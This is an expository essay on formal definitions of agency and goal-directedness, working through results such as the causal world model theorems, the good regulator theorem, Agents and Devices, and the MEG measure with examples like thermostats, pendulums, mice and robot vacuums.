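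Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, traced the causes of such creatures' movements back through up to 15 time steps and compared the contributions of the sensors and the hidden elements. Creatures that had evolved to do the task with one sensor instead of two relied more on hidden elements, as expected if they had to remember what they could no longer see. Among creatures with two sensors, those with a harder task had longer chains of internal causes than those with the easy task, but the hidden elements' share was about the same.

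A large share of internal causes isn't enough for agency, because an undisturbed double pendulum has no sensors and its own earlier state determines each movement. Its rods also constrain each other, so it may well count as integrated. Juel and colleagues suggest a definition that also requires an agent to define and maintain its own causal boundary. The pendulum does nothing to maintain its joints, so this requirement excludes it, much as closure of constraints did.

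*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* names Kenton and his co-authors among those who model agents from outside, and objects that predicting behaviour doesn't explain what starts an act. It proposes a system with two laws, which in simplified form are

$$x_{t+1}=p\big(x_t,\varepsilon(c_t,x_t)\big),\qquad c_{T+1}=P(c_T,w_T).$$

Here $x$ is the physical state of the brain, the body and their surroundings, and $c$ is a string of symbols that specifies an equation for the brain to satisfy. The error $\varepsilon$ measures how far the brain is from satisfying it. The first law reduces the error, as a thermostat does, while the second changes the equation and can depend on other variables $w$. The paper identifies the second law with the "I" that initiates an act. Without the second law, the equation would never change, and the higher level would add nothing to what the physical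 state already determines.

It is doubtful that this gives us two levels of cause. Something physical has to store the symbols, and if we count that storage as part of the physical state, we can combine the two laws into one. A system that nobody would call self-determining also seems to fit the model. We could let a double pendulum determine which equation applies, one when it swings left and another when it swings right. The second law would then be independent of the first, and the source of each change would be inside the system. The paper concedes that it isn't yet clear how a system would determine meaningful goals internally.

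The adaptation test excludes this device, because the pendulum would keep choosing in the same way if the consequences of both equations changed. A weakness of the test is that a system's designers may do the adapting. Accounts of internal causes address this weakness, and we could combine them with the test by requiring that the adaptation take place within the system itself. Mr Jones would meet this requirement, but the thermostat, the thermometer and the toy would not, and a single bacterium probably would not either. A system that adapts in this way must somehow register that its actions now have different effects, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that sufficiently flexible goal-directed agents must acquire a model of the world.

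## Whether an agent must understand cause and effect

Noticing that an action no longer works is much easier than understanding why. In 2023, MacDermott and colleagues announced a forthcoming result that adaptation requires a causal model. Such a model represents which variables affect which, well enough to predict the results of interventions. If adaptation is also the most important feature of agency, as they believe, every agent would seem to need a causal model. But the theorems behind this claim concern systems that perform well across a very wide range of conditions or goals, and many agents don't.

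### Three ways to have a model

In the weakest sense, a system has a causal model if it behaves as if it had one. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. These beliefs needn't be true or correspond to anything in the person's head. *General agents contain world models* points out that we may even be able to assign beliefs and preferences to a policy that picks its actions at random.

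A stronger requirement is that someone could recover a model of the real environment from the system's behaviour. The behaviour must then depend on how the environment works, so that a different environment would have required different behaviour.

The strongest requirement is that some part of the system represents the environment, and that changing this part changes the behaviour to match. Researchers found such a representation of the board inside a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. They usually look for these representations by training a second program to read the network, so it may be unclear which of the two contains the representation.

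The phrase "world model" doesn't distinguish these senses. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people have used it for predictors, video generators and learned simulators.

### Reading causes off a choice of shoes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a theorem about recovering causes from decisions. Their decision-maker picks an option, perhaps after observing part of the environment, and receives a utility that depends on the option and the environment's state. Its regret is the expected utility it loses by not choosing optimally:

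$$\delta=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U],$$

where $\pi$ is its policy and $\pi^*$ the best one.

We then intervene on the environment, either by fixing a variable's value or by changing it with a rule that depends only on that variable, such as adding 3 or swapping yes and no. We may also mix interventions, making one with probability $q$ and another with probability $1-q$. The decision-maker knows what change we are making but can't practise under it. Its regret must stay within a fixed limit for every intervention on every variable, and for every mixture.

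Suppose Mr Jones's neighbour has to choose between boots and sandals before she can see whether the path is wet. The right shoes are worth 1 to her and the wrong ones 0. The path is wet 80% of the time when his sprinkler is on and 10% of the time when it is off. We don't know these percentages, but she always chooses optimally, so we can work them out from her choices.

We tell her that with probability $q$ we will turn the sprinkler on and leave the path alone, and that otherwise we will dry the path. The path is then wet with probability $0.8q$, so she switches from sandals to boots when $q$ passes 0.625. If $p$ is the unknown chance that the path is wet with the sprinkler on, she switches where $pq=\tfrac12$, which gives

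$$p=\frac{1}{2q_{\text{crit}}}=\frac{1}{2\times0.625}=0.8.$$

With the sprinkler off, we mix in wetting the path instead of drying it. She now switches at about 0.556, which gives us 0.1. The two figures differ, so the sprinkler affects the path. Using another mixture, in which we leave the sprinkler alone, we can work out how often it is on, although she never sees it.

Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost every environment that meets their conditions, the optimal choices under all the interventions determine the whole causal graph of the variables that influence the utility, along with all its probabilities. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when one variable changes how much another varies but not its average, and only the average matters.

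If the neighbour makes mistakes, we learn less. With a permitted regret of 0.05, she might switch anywhere between about 0.594 and 0.656, so we could only narrow $p$ to between 0.76 and 0.84. In general, our error grows in proportion to the regret while the regret is small, and we may miss weak causal links. Conversely, a good enough causal model is enough to work out near-optimal decisions under every intervention.

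The theorem applies only when the decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines the utility. It applies to the neighbour, because her choice of shoes doesn't affect whether the path is wet. It doesn't apply to Mr Jones at his sprinkler, a thermostat or a robot crossing a room, because their actions do affect that part of the environment. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. But the current theorem excludes most of the systems whose agency we have been discussing, and it includes non-agents such as image classifiers.

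### Following either-or instructions

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Everitt and two further co-authors turned from changes in the environment to changes of goal, in a setting where actions do affect the environment. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, the agent sees the current state exactly, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The theorem therefore assumes that the whole environment is reachable, and concerns what a system needs to make use of this.

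A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. We can put simple goals in sequence and offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, so $\delta$ is now a relative shortfall.

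Consider the vacuum cleaner in its corridor, whose move right from square 2 succeeds nine times in ten. We give it an either-or goal:

- Move left now, then try to move right from square 2 ten times in all and succeed at most $k$ times.
- Move right now, then make the same ten attempts and succeed more than $k$ times.

The opening move doesn't affect the later attempts. It only commits the robot to a bet on how they will go.

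| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Best opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | Right |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | Right |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Left |

The best opening move changes at $k=9$, and dividing 9 by the ten attempts gives 0.9, the probability we were looking for. We can recover all the transition probabilities by asking similar questions about every square, move and outcome.

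The robot doesn't have to be perfect. To bet the wrong way at $k=9$, it would have to accept a 0.35 chance of success when 0.65 was available, a shortfall of 46%. Any robot with a smaller $\delta$ therefore switches in the same place. In general, the estimate $\hat P$ of a transition probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt takes two steps and the opening move adds one. For a perfect robot, the error is at most 0.095 with ten attempts and at most 0.03 with 100. Even if a robot succeeds only a tenth as often as it could on these longer goals, its policy must determine the probability to within 0.095. The error can still be large compared with a very small probability, so an agent may know little about rare events.

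This result doesn't apply to short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals that their next action can achieve. To reach square 3 in a single step, the robot needs to know only that moving right is more likely to work than moving left, and it makes the same choice whether the move succeeds 90% or 60% of the time. The paper proves that we can't recover any bound on the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent always acts optimally. Its choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions had the same effects, whatever those effects were.

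The researchers also tried a simpler version of the recovery procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For the deepest goals, the average error fell from 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow, yet the procedure still worked well on average. But all these agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model. It doesn't test how well an agent could do without one.

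Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses similar bets but allows the agent to choose randomly and requires only that its regret be low on average. Suppose the better bet succeeds with probability $\tfrac12+m$, the worse one with probability $\tfrac12-m$, and the agent picks the worse one with probability $w$. Its relative regret is then

$$\delta=w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

For the robot at $k=9$, $m$ is about 0.15, so a regret of 5% means it bets the wrong way about 11% of the time. Nayebi also proves that agents that see only part of the state need a memory that distinguishes histories with different prospects. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem in a similar direction, and also to less general agents.

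The model we recover from the robot contains less causal knowledge than the one we recovered from the neighbour. Suppose pressing a switch starts a lamp and a fan together. A robot could predict both perfectly without knowing whether the lamp's circuit feeds the fan or the fan's circuit feeds the lamp. It would need to know this only if someone might cut one of the circuits. Pursuing new goals in a familiar environment therefore takes strictly less causal knowledge than coping with changes to the environment. Nayebi adds that we generally can't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently, even with a perfect record of what each action does.

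### Steering with little or no model

A thermostat that turns the heater on below 20 degrees works in both a draughty room and a well-insulated one, and it would still work if we doubled the heater's power. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the room from its rule, except that the heater warms it. A bacterium likewise needs no map of where the nutrient is. We can't offer it an either-or bet, because it has no way to take on a new goal. A fixed correction rule may be enough even to hold a chaotic system on an orbit.

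One could reply that the thermostat is arguably not an agent. But MacDermott and colleagues list bacteria as agents, so their claim, read strictly, implies that each bacterium has a causal model.

Perhaps the model belongs to evolution, as the bacterium's adaptation seemed to. Richens and Everitt allow for such cases, because they also consider systems that receive new data after a change. The old and new data together must then contain the causal information. A population of bacteria gets its new data when some of them die and others multiply, and no single bacterium has to contain the information.

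A system can also adapt quickly without a causal model. The robot with two door buttons needs only one failure to recover from a swap. It could not use a warning that we were about to swap the buttons, whereas the neighbour chose her shoes because of a similar announcement. The 2024 paper's main result about agents concerns adaptation without retraining, so it doesn't cover this robot. The claim that adaptation requires a causal model is therefore too strong, unless "adaptation" means adapting to a wide range of changes without trial and error.

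The theorems support the claim that robust and general competence requires a causal model. To conclude that agency requires one, we would also have to assume that every agent has such competence. Cats are agents without it, and so are people on their first day in an unfamiliar job. We could instead define agents as systems that represent and assess possible actions, but then every agent would have a model by definition, and we wouldn't need a theorem to show it.

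### A weather simulator

A causal model isn't sufficient for agency either. A weather simulator represents how pressure, temperature and moisture affect one another, and we can intervene in it, for example by warming the sea by two degrees to see how rainfall changes. It therefore has a causal model in the strongest of the three senses. But it doesn't steer anything. Although its forecasts may lead people to evacuate a town, it would produce the same forecasts if people reacted differently.

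The simulator nevertheless fits the setting of the 2024 theorem. We can treat each forecast as a decision and its accuracy as the utility, and the forecasts don't affect the weather. If they stayed accurate under every intervention, the theorem would correctly imply that the simulator had a causal model. Richens and Everitt describe agents as adaptive, as *Discovering Agents* does, but their proof uses only the limit on regret. The theorem therefore covers good decisions in a broad sense that includes pure prediction.

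If someone connected the simulator to a planner that opens and closes a dam's gates to prevent floods, the combined system might well be an agent. The simulator would make that system more capable, but the planner, the gates and the goal of preventing floods would all have been added to it. Some AI safety researchers rely on this difference when they propose avoiding the dangers of agents by building systems that only predict.

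### Agent-like behaviour and agent-like insides

The theorems are part of a wider inquiry into whether a system that behaves like an agent must be built like one. In a common view, an agent contains a model of the world, a representation of what it values, and a planner that uses the model to find actions leading to valued outcomes.

Behaviour is weak evidence of such internal structure if the tests are too similar. A robot can get out of any maze without loops by following the left-hand wall, with no map or plan. Nayebi makes the same point about his own results, saying that the tasks determine which structure an agent needs, and that it can't be proved that an agent must distinguish states if its goals never require it to.

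More varied tests don't rule out a look-up table that lists an action for every possible history of observations. Over a fixed period, such a table can reproduce the behaviour of any deterministic agent without planning. But even if each observation is a single yes or no, there are about $1.3\times10^{30}$ histories of length 100, far more than all the world's computers could store. We might therefore consider only systems with short descriptions, since a short program can't act well in many situations unless it exploits some regularity in them. Such a program still need not contain a planner or a representation of its values.

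The recovery procedure in *General agents contain world models* uses only the policy, so we can't use it to distinguish a look-up table from a planner. If a table gave the right first move for every either-or goal, we could calculate the transition probabilities from it as we did with the robot. The table would have a model in the sense that we could recover one, though whoever filled it in would have done all the planning. The paper therefore claims that the policy encodes a model of the world, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

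### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby gave an early and influential answer in the title of their 1970 paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System," but they proved much less. Under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible can always respond to a given state of the system in the same way, and they treated this mapping from states to responses as the model. But the response may be the same in every state. If a greenhouse always loses heat at the same rate, a heater stuck on one setting may keep it at a steady temperature. The heater would then count as a model of the greenhouse even though it detects nothing about the greenhouse.

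In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) add that the proof covers only good regulators that aren't needlessly complex. They also note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform their tasks with no apparent model.

Virgo and colleagues start their own version with an agent, an environment and a set of good states, such as those in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if the good states include some collection that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it receives new input. These beliefs specify only which states are possible, without probabilities. For example, an observer might interpret "heater on" as the belief that the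 room is between 19 and 21 degrees. The beliefs may also be trivial, like those of the stuck heater, which would never rule anything out.

This theorem needs far weaker assumptions than the original, but it guarantees a model only in the as-if sense. The observer chooses which states count as good and attributes beliefs to the system, and another observer might choose differently. Virgo and colleagues accept this but add that the choice isn't arbitrary, because the system's behaviour has to fit the interpretation.

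As with convergence, a rock at the bottom of a valley passes the test if we choose the good states to suit it. An undisturbed double pendulum also passes if the good states are those with no more energy than it has now. We could therefore say the rock has beliefs about the valley, but that wouldn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from its weight and the slope of the ground.

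## Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

For Dennett, a system has goals if treating it as having beliefs and goals helps us predict what it does. A chess program meets this criterion, unlike a rock. Hardly anyone could predict the program's next move from the currents in its circuits, but a decent player who assumes that it wants to win can often guess the move.

Dennett calls our ways of predicting a system "stances". In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the system's materials. In the design stance, we assume that the system works as its designers intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it should do given certain beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do it. For Dennett, a system has goals if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour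 better than the alternatives, even if nothing inside the system resembles a goal.

One explanation of behaviour can be better than another because it is more accurate, or because it is just as accurate and takes less work. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates this with three of Dennett's examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws already explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go well without searching ahead, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" takes a few words.

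### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. They call a system that we describe by its goal an agent, and one that we describe by a rule from inputs to outputs a device. Let $M_g$ be the probability that the agent hypotheses together give to the observed behaviour, and $M_d$ the probability that the device hypotheses give to it. If we start with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives

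$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device looks up its move in a table, based on its last move and what is in front of it. An agent wants one of the balloons and usually takes a best move towards it, but makes a mistake with a fixed probability. The calculation averages over this mistake probability. The table below lists the loss for each kind of hypothesis, defined as minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so lower is better.

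| What the triangle does | Loss as a device | Loss as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
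| Makes 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

A difference of 6.85 in the second row means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The roundabout route still counts as an agent's because that balloon is hard to reach at all. In the fourth row, a rule for turning at walls predicts the triangle's path much better than the goal of reaching any of the four balloons does, though the triangle might also be described as wanting to avoid walls.

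The result in the fifth row depends on the researchers' decision to let the triangle switch goals occasionally under the agent hypotheses. Without this allowance, the agent's loss is 92.14 and the same path looks like a device's.

In the last row, the triangle gets a 92% probability of being a device, although it follows no rule. Guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have given a loss of $100\ln 4\approx138.6$, lower than under either hypothesis. The calculation assumes that the triangle is either an agent or a device, so the 92% means only that the device hypotheses did less badly.

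We can make the sequence chaotic by letting the triangle choose its moves with the doubling map. It reads the first two binary digits of a number as up, down, left or right, doubles the number twice and reads again. From a typical starting number, the moves look as random as before. The triangle is now completely mechanical, but we still can't predict its moves from the table of last moves and walls, or from a desire for balloons. If we allow every computer program as a device hypothesis, a short program predicts all the moves from a starting number like $\pi-3$. For a typical starting number, the program has to contain all 200 digits that determine 100 moves, so it is no shorter than a list of the moves. A goal doesn't help in any of these cases, so the criterion correctly counts neither chaotic nor random movement as goal-directed, and we didn't have to decide beforehand whether the moves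 were the triangle's own.

The bacterium is a borderline case, like the thermostat. Biologists can say roughly how it finds food. It keeps swimming while the concentration of food rises and changes direction more often when it falls. That rule is about as short as "it wants food". Before anyone knew the rule, the goal would have been the better description, so discovering the rule would have made the bacterium less of an agent, though it swam exactly as before. Orseau and colleagues accept this sort of consequence, since they call their definition relative and say that the probability reflects the observer's background knowledge. Dung also takes his notion of a goal from Dennett, but he thinks the intentional stance lets us notice patterns in behaviour that are there anyway, so goals do not exist only relative to an interpreter.

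### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* compares the goal hypothesis with pure chance instead of with a mechanical rule. The paper uses maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how well the pursuit of $U$ predicts $D$, where $U$ is a utility function that the system might be pursuing and $D$ is a variable that might be a decision.

This requires a model of how a system that pursues $U$ would behave, and such a system may be clumsy. For every level of expected utility that the system could achieve, the paper takes the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. If $\Pi_U$ is the set of these policies, a system with policy $\pi$ scores

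$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln\hat\pi(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\ln\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

$\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the decision depends on, and $|D|$ is the number of options.

In the paper's example, a mouse starts on the middle one of three squares, with cheese on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Let $U$ be $+1$ if it gets the cheese and $-1$ if it doesn't. For a single decision, the policies in $\Pi_U$ choose each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U]}$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. Setting $\beta=\ln 2$ gives

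$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}=\frac{2}{2+\tfrac12}=0.8,$$

which matches the mouse exactly. The score is therefore

$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln 0.5\approx-0.50+0.69=0.19\text{ nats}.$$

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores zero. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that gets it 80% of the time, because the two results are equally unlikely to happen by chance. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because $\beta$ halves to compensate.

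No system can score more than the sum of $\ln|D|$ over its decisions. The number of options therefore limits the score, and a system with only one option always gets zero. More options raise the limit, but they aren't themselves evidence of a goal. A system that chooses at random among a hundred options also scores zero, while a person with locked-in syndrome who answers a long series of yes-or-no questions can score very high. The total also grows with the number of decisions, so MEG is better understood as an amount of evidence than as a degree of agency. For example, the 80% mouse would score 19 nats over 100 separate trials, far more than the perfect mouse scores in one.

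### Walking along a cliff

The researchers tested MEG in CliffWorld, a four-by-ten grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between them, and 30% of the time the wind blows the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for entering a cliff square and loses 1 for entering any other square.

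They first tested policies that act at random with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. They scored each policy against the true reward, and then against a fitted reward, for which a small neural network assigned values to squares to predict the policy as well as it could. At a probability of 0.1, the scores were 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the fitted one. At 0.5 they fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and at 0.9 both were close to zero.

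The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprising for a policy that is right most of the time. One likely reason is that the policies in $\Pi_U$ make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this policy was as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. The score depends on which mistakes we expect a goal-seeker to make. Orseau and colleagues expect all mistakes to be equally likely, and would presumably have judged the same policy more favourably.

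In the second experiment, the policies were optimal but the goal grew from one square to four. The score against the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, because a larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. The score rose slightly, to 18.9, for the four-square goal. The fitted score stayed between 32 and 35 throughout, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicted its path well. For the one-square goal, the fitted score was 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the true reward. The best possible fit should score at least as high as the true reward if the network can represent that reward, so the search probably missed the best fit. According to the paper, the method guarantees only a lower bound.

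These experiments show that the measure can distinguish purposeful policies from random ones, but they don't include a mechanical system that reliably ends up in one place, such as the ball in a bowl. We can treat the ball's direction as a decision, the side of the bowl it is on as what it observes, and its height as the target. The ball always rolls towards the bottom, so it scores 0.69 nats, the same as the perfect mouse. A loaded coin that lands heads 80% of the time, much like the one Yudkowsky warned about, scores 0.19 if the target is heads. To exclude such cases, we have to compare the goal with a simple mechanical rule as well as with chance, as *Agents and Devices* does.

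### A utility made to fit

Suppose a mouse makes ten moves, and a coin toss decides where the cheese is for each one. The mouse chooses left or right by the first digit of a number, which it doubles after each move. Wherever the cheese is, the mouse goes towards it half the time, so its score for cheese is zero. A mouse that chooses by tossing a coin also scores zero. So when we state the utility in advance, neither chaotic nor random behaviour counts as goal-directed under this measure.

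Suppose we invent, for each mouse, a utility that gives one point for making exactly the ten moves it made. Both mice then get the highest possible score, $10\ln2\approx6.9$ nats. Running the coin-tossing mouse again corrects its score, because its moves will differ, and over many runs no utility will score above zero. Rerunning doesn't correct the doubling mouse's score if it always starts from the same number, because it will repeat the same ten moves.

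McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that this problem is general. They interpret a system by attributing to it a goal and a belief about its environment. Every system has at least one interpretation, perhaps a trivial one, in which it acts optimally. For every deterministic system, such as a double pendulum, there is also an interpretation in which no other behaviour would be optimal. We can construct it by supposing the system believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently ruin its chances of achieving its goal.

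McGregor and colleagues regard this as a challenge for anyone who tries to detect agents by their behaviour, and name *Agents and Devices* as one such attempt. It is also a problem for *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022), which proposes checking whether a system's physical workings are consistent with its having beliefs and a goal, instead of comparing predictions. This test is too easy to pass, because the system only has to be consistent with some goal. McGregor and colleagues admit that their own framework can't determine which interpretations are useful, and suspect that the answer depends on the limits on what a system can remember and compute.

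One remedy, suggested in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, is to let utilities depend on states but not on the system's own actions. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner starts on the middle square of its corridor of five, and its program makes it go right, left and left again, so that it visits squares 4, 3 and 2. If a utility may depend on the time as well as the square, it can reward the robot for being on each of these squares at the right moment, and the robot scores the maximum of $3\ln 2\approx2.08$ nats. If a square must be worth the same at all times, going left, right and right has the same total utility, since that route visits the same squares in reverse. The total utilities of the routes 4, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 2 average to that of the robot's own route, so they can't both be worse. At best, all four routes are equally good, and the utility predicts the robot's route with a probability of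 one quarter, which gives a score of only $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats. This remaining score corresponds to a goal such as staying off the end squares, which does fit this short record.

The restriction reduces overfitting, but someone has to choose the class of candidate goals. A class that is too wide will fit any behaviour, while one that is too narrow may leave out the system's goal, in which case a low score shows only that the goal was not in the class. The score can also change if we record a target as yes or no instead of in fine detail.

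### Paying for complexity

The other remedy is to allow any utility but give complicated ones a low prior probability. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$ for a utility that takes $\ell$ bits to write down. A utility that rewards exactly the triangle's 100 random moves has to list them, which takes 200 bits if there are four possible moves. It predicts every move with certainty, so its total contribution is about $2^{-200}$. Random guessing gives the same record a probability of $4^{-100}=2^{-200}$, so the invented utility has no advantage, because its accuracy only offsets its low prior. A utility that specifies which of four balloons the triangle wants takes just 2 bits, so its prior weight is $2^{-2}$.

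Lengths depend on the language in which we write. Usually this matters less as we gather more data, but it matters a great deal for the choice between agent and device. We can turn any agent hypothesis into a device hypothesis by writing a program that contains the goal and a planner. Orseau and colleagues call the added part an interpreter. If it takes $c$ bits, then

$$M_d\ge 2^{-c}M_g,$$

so the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed $2^c$, however long we watch. In a language with a planner built in, $c$ is close to zero, and not even a chess champion could count as clearly more of an agent than a device.

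One solution is to penalise programs for the time they take to run. This penalises devices that plan, but not the planning in the agent hypotheses, so everything may now look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving utilities a weight of, say, $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$. They give no reason for choosing 2 rather than 1.5 or 3, and the choice could decide close cases. In their experiments they avoided the problem by considering only four goals and one kind of table.

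A constant utility is the simplest possible utility, so we can't exclude it by penalising length. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that every variable acts optimally if all outcomes are worth the same, and that this interpretation makes no false predictions because it makes no substantive ones. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in response to some change in the other mechanisms. This excludes the kicked pendulum, whose kicks have the same probabilities whatever we do to the rest of the system. As written, the definition still admits a robot that takes a different route whenever we repaint a distant fence, because the robot responds to a change and any response is optimal under a constant utility.

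### Four claims about frames

Abel and colleagues conclude from problems like these that we can't say whether a system is an agent until we choose a frame. They make a separate claim for each of the four properties they require of an agent. Three of these properties are close to the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues.

- *Individuality* depends on where we draw the boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand may be part of the person or part of what they are exploring. With a learning program, we could include its random number generator and its whole neural network, or only the last few layers. The best policy for the program can differ from one boundary to another.
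- *Being the source of an action* depends on the choice of causal variables. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't seem to be the source of its fall, whereas a bird does seem to be the source of its wingbeats. But there are causal models of a single situation in which one choice of variables reveals an agent and another doesn't.
- *Having a goal* depends on which goals we count as meaningful. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees can be said to want 20 degrees. To dismiss this goal, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals.
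- *Adaptivity* depends on which changes in behaviour count. A fixed rule from inputs to outputs adapts if any change of output is enough, but it doesn't adapt if the rule itself has to change.

A system is an agent only if it has all four properties, so if each property depends on a frame, agency does too. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. They present the argument as purely philosophical and leave the exact definition of a frame to later work.

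The claim about boundaries is the least troubling, because a person and a person holding a stick are two different systems. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument doesn't rest on that claim alone. The other three claims show that a bad or unusual frame can change the answer, but not yet that two equally good frames can disagree.

### Giving a pendulum an action

A double pendulum can easily seem to have agency, depending on where we draw the boundary between system and environment. Hafez and colleagues treat it as a system without actions because they draw the boundary around both rods. If we draw it around the upper rod alone, the lower rod becomes the environment, and we can call the upper rod's pull on it an action.

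The upper rod should now qualify as an agent under the three conditions of Hafez and colleagues, even though nothing about the pendulum has changed. The upper rod can pull on the lower rod in different ways when the lower rod has the same position and speed, so the observed state doesn't determine the action. The pull affects where the lower rod goes next. In a long, steady record, the required asymmetry then follows. If we also count every pull the upper rod might exert as an available option, the upper rod has a large reachable set.

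We can get the same result by keeping the boundary and changing the variables. We might record only whether each rod hangs to the left or the right and call the rest of its motion an action. We can calculate the effect of such a change in the doubling map, taking the state to be the first binary digit of the number and the action to be the second. After one step, the second digit becomes the first, so the action completely determines the next state. This gives one bit of choice, one bit of effect and an asymmetry of −1 bit. The shared fraction $P$ is $1/(1+1+1)$, or one third, which is what Hafez and colleagues found for their simulated runners.

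Someone who records only the first digit has to guess what it will be next. If they record two digits as the state, they can always predict it correctly without mentioning an action, because what looked like a choice was the digit they had left out.

The upper rod's pull likewise follows from the positions and speeds of both rods, and supposing that the rod wants something doesn't improve the prediction. Physicists have one description of the pendulum that sounds like a goal but has no advantage over the physical stance. Of all the paths between two given positions in a given time, the pendulum takes one for which a quantity called the action is stationary, meaning that small changes to the path hardly affect the action. This principle takes the end position as given, so to predict where the pendulum will go, physicists derive the ordinary equations of motion from it.

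### A mouse that wants cheese, or something yellow

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by looking for goals inside a system. Much of their argument is against MEG.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin with a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. All its routes are equally good for getting cheese, so wandering is as good as searching, and they object that this makes the mouse goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. But MEG is zero here, as it must be whenever a system can't affect the utility. They acknowledge this and reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid. That is true, but it means only that a grid without cheese can't provide evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

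Their question about exactly what the mouse wants is harder. It may want this piece of cheese or any piece, to eat it now or to keep it, or only to stop feeling hungry. It might even be looking for something yellow. However precisely we state the goal, we can add another condition, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit both versions. A theorem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* confirms part of this. If a system can influence a target only through certain intermediate steps, it scores at least as high for those steps as for the target. An agent working towards a goal for next week therefore also seems to be working towards one for tomorrow, and we can't tell from the score which it cares about.

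Experiments can settle some of these questions. We can offer the mouse a yellow sponge, or make the cheese inedible until tomorrow. *Discovering Agents* similarly separates means from ends by breaking the link between them. We can't test every version of the goal, because there are always more, but we can still know that the mouse has a goal without knowing which one. Wanting cheese and wanting yellow things both predict its movements better than chance, and neither helps to predict a double pendulum.

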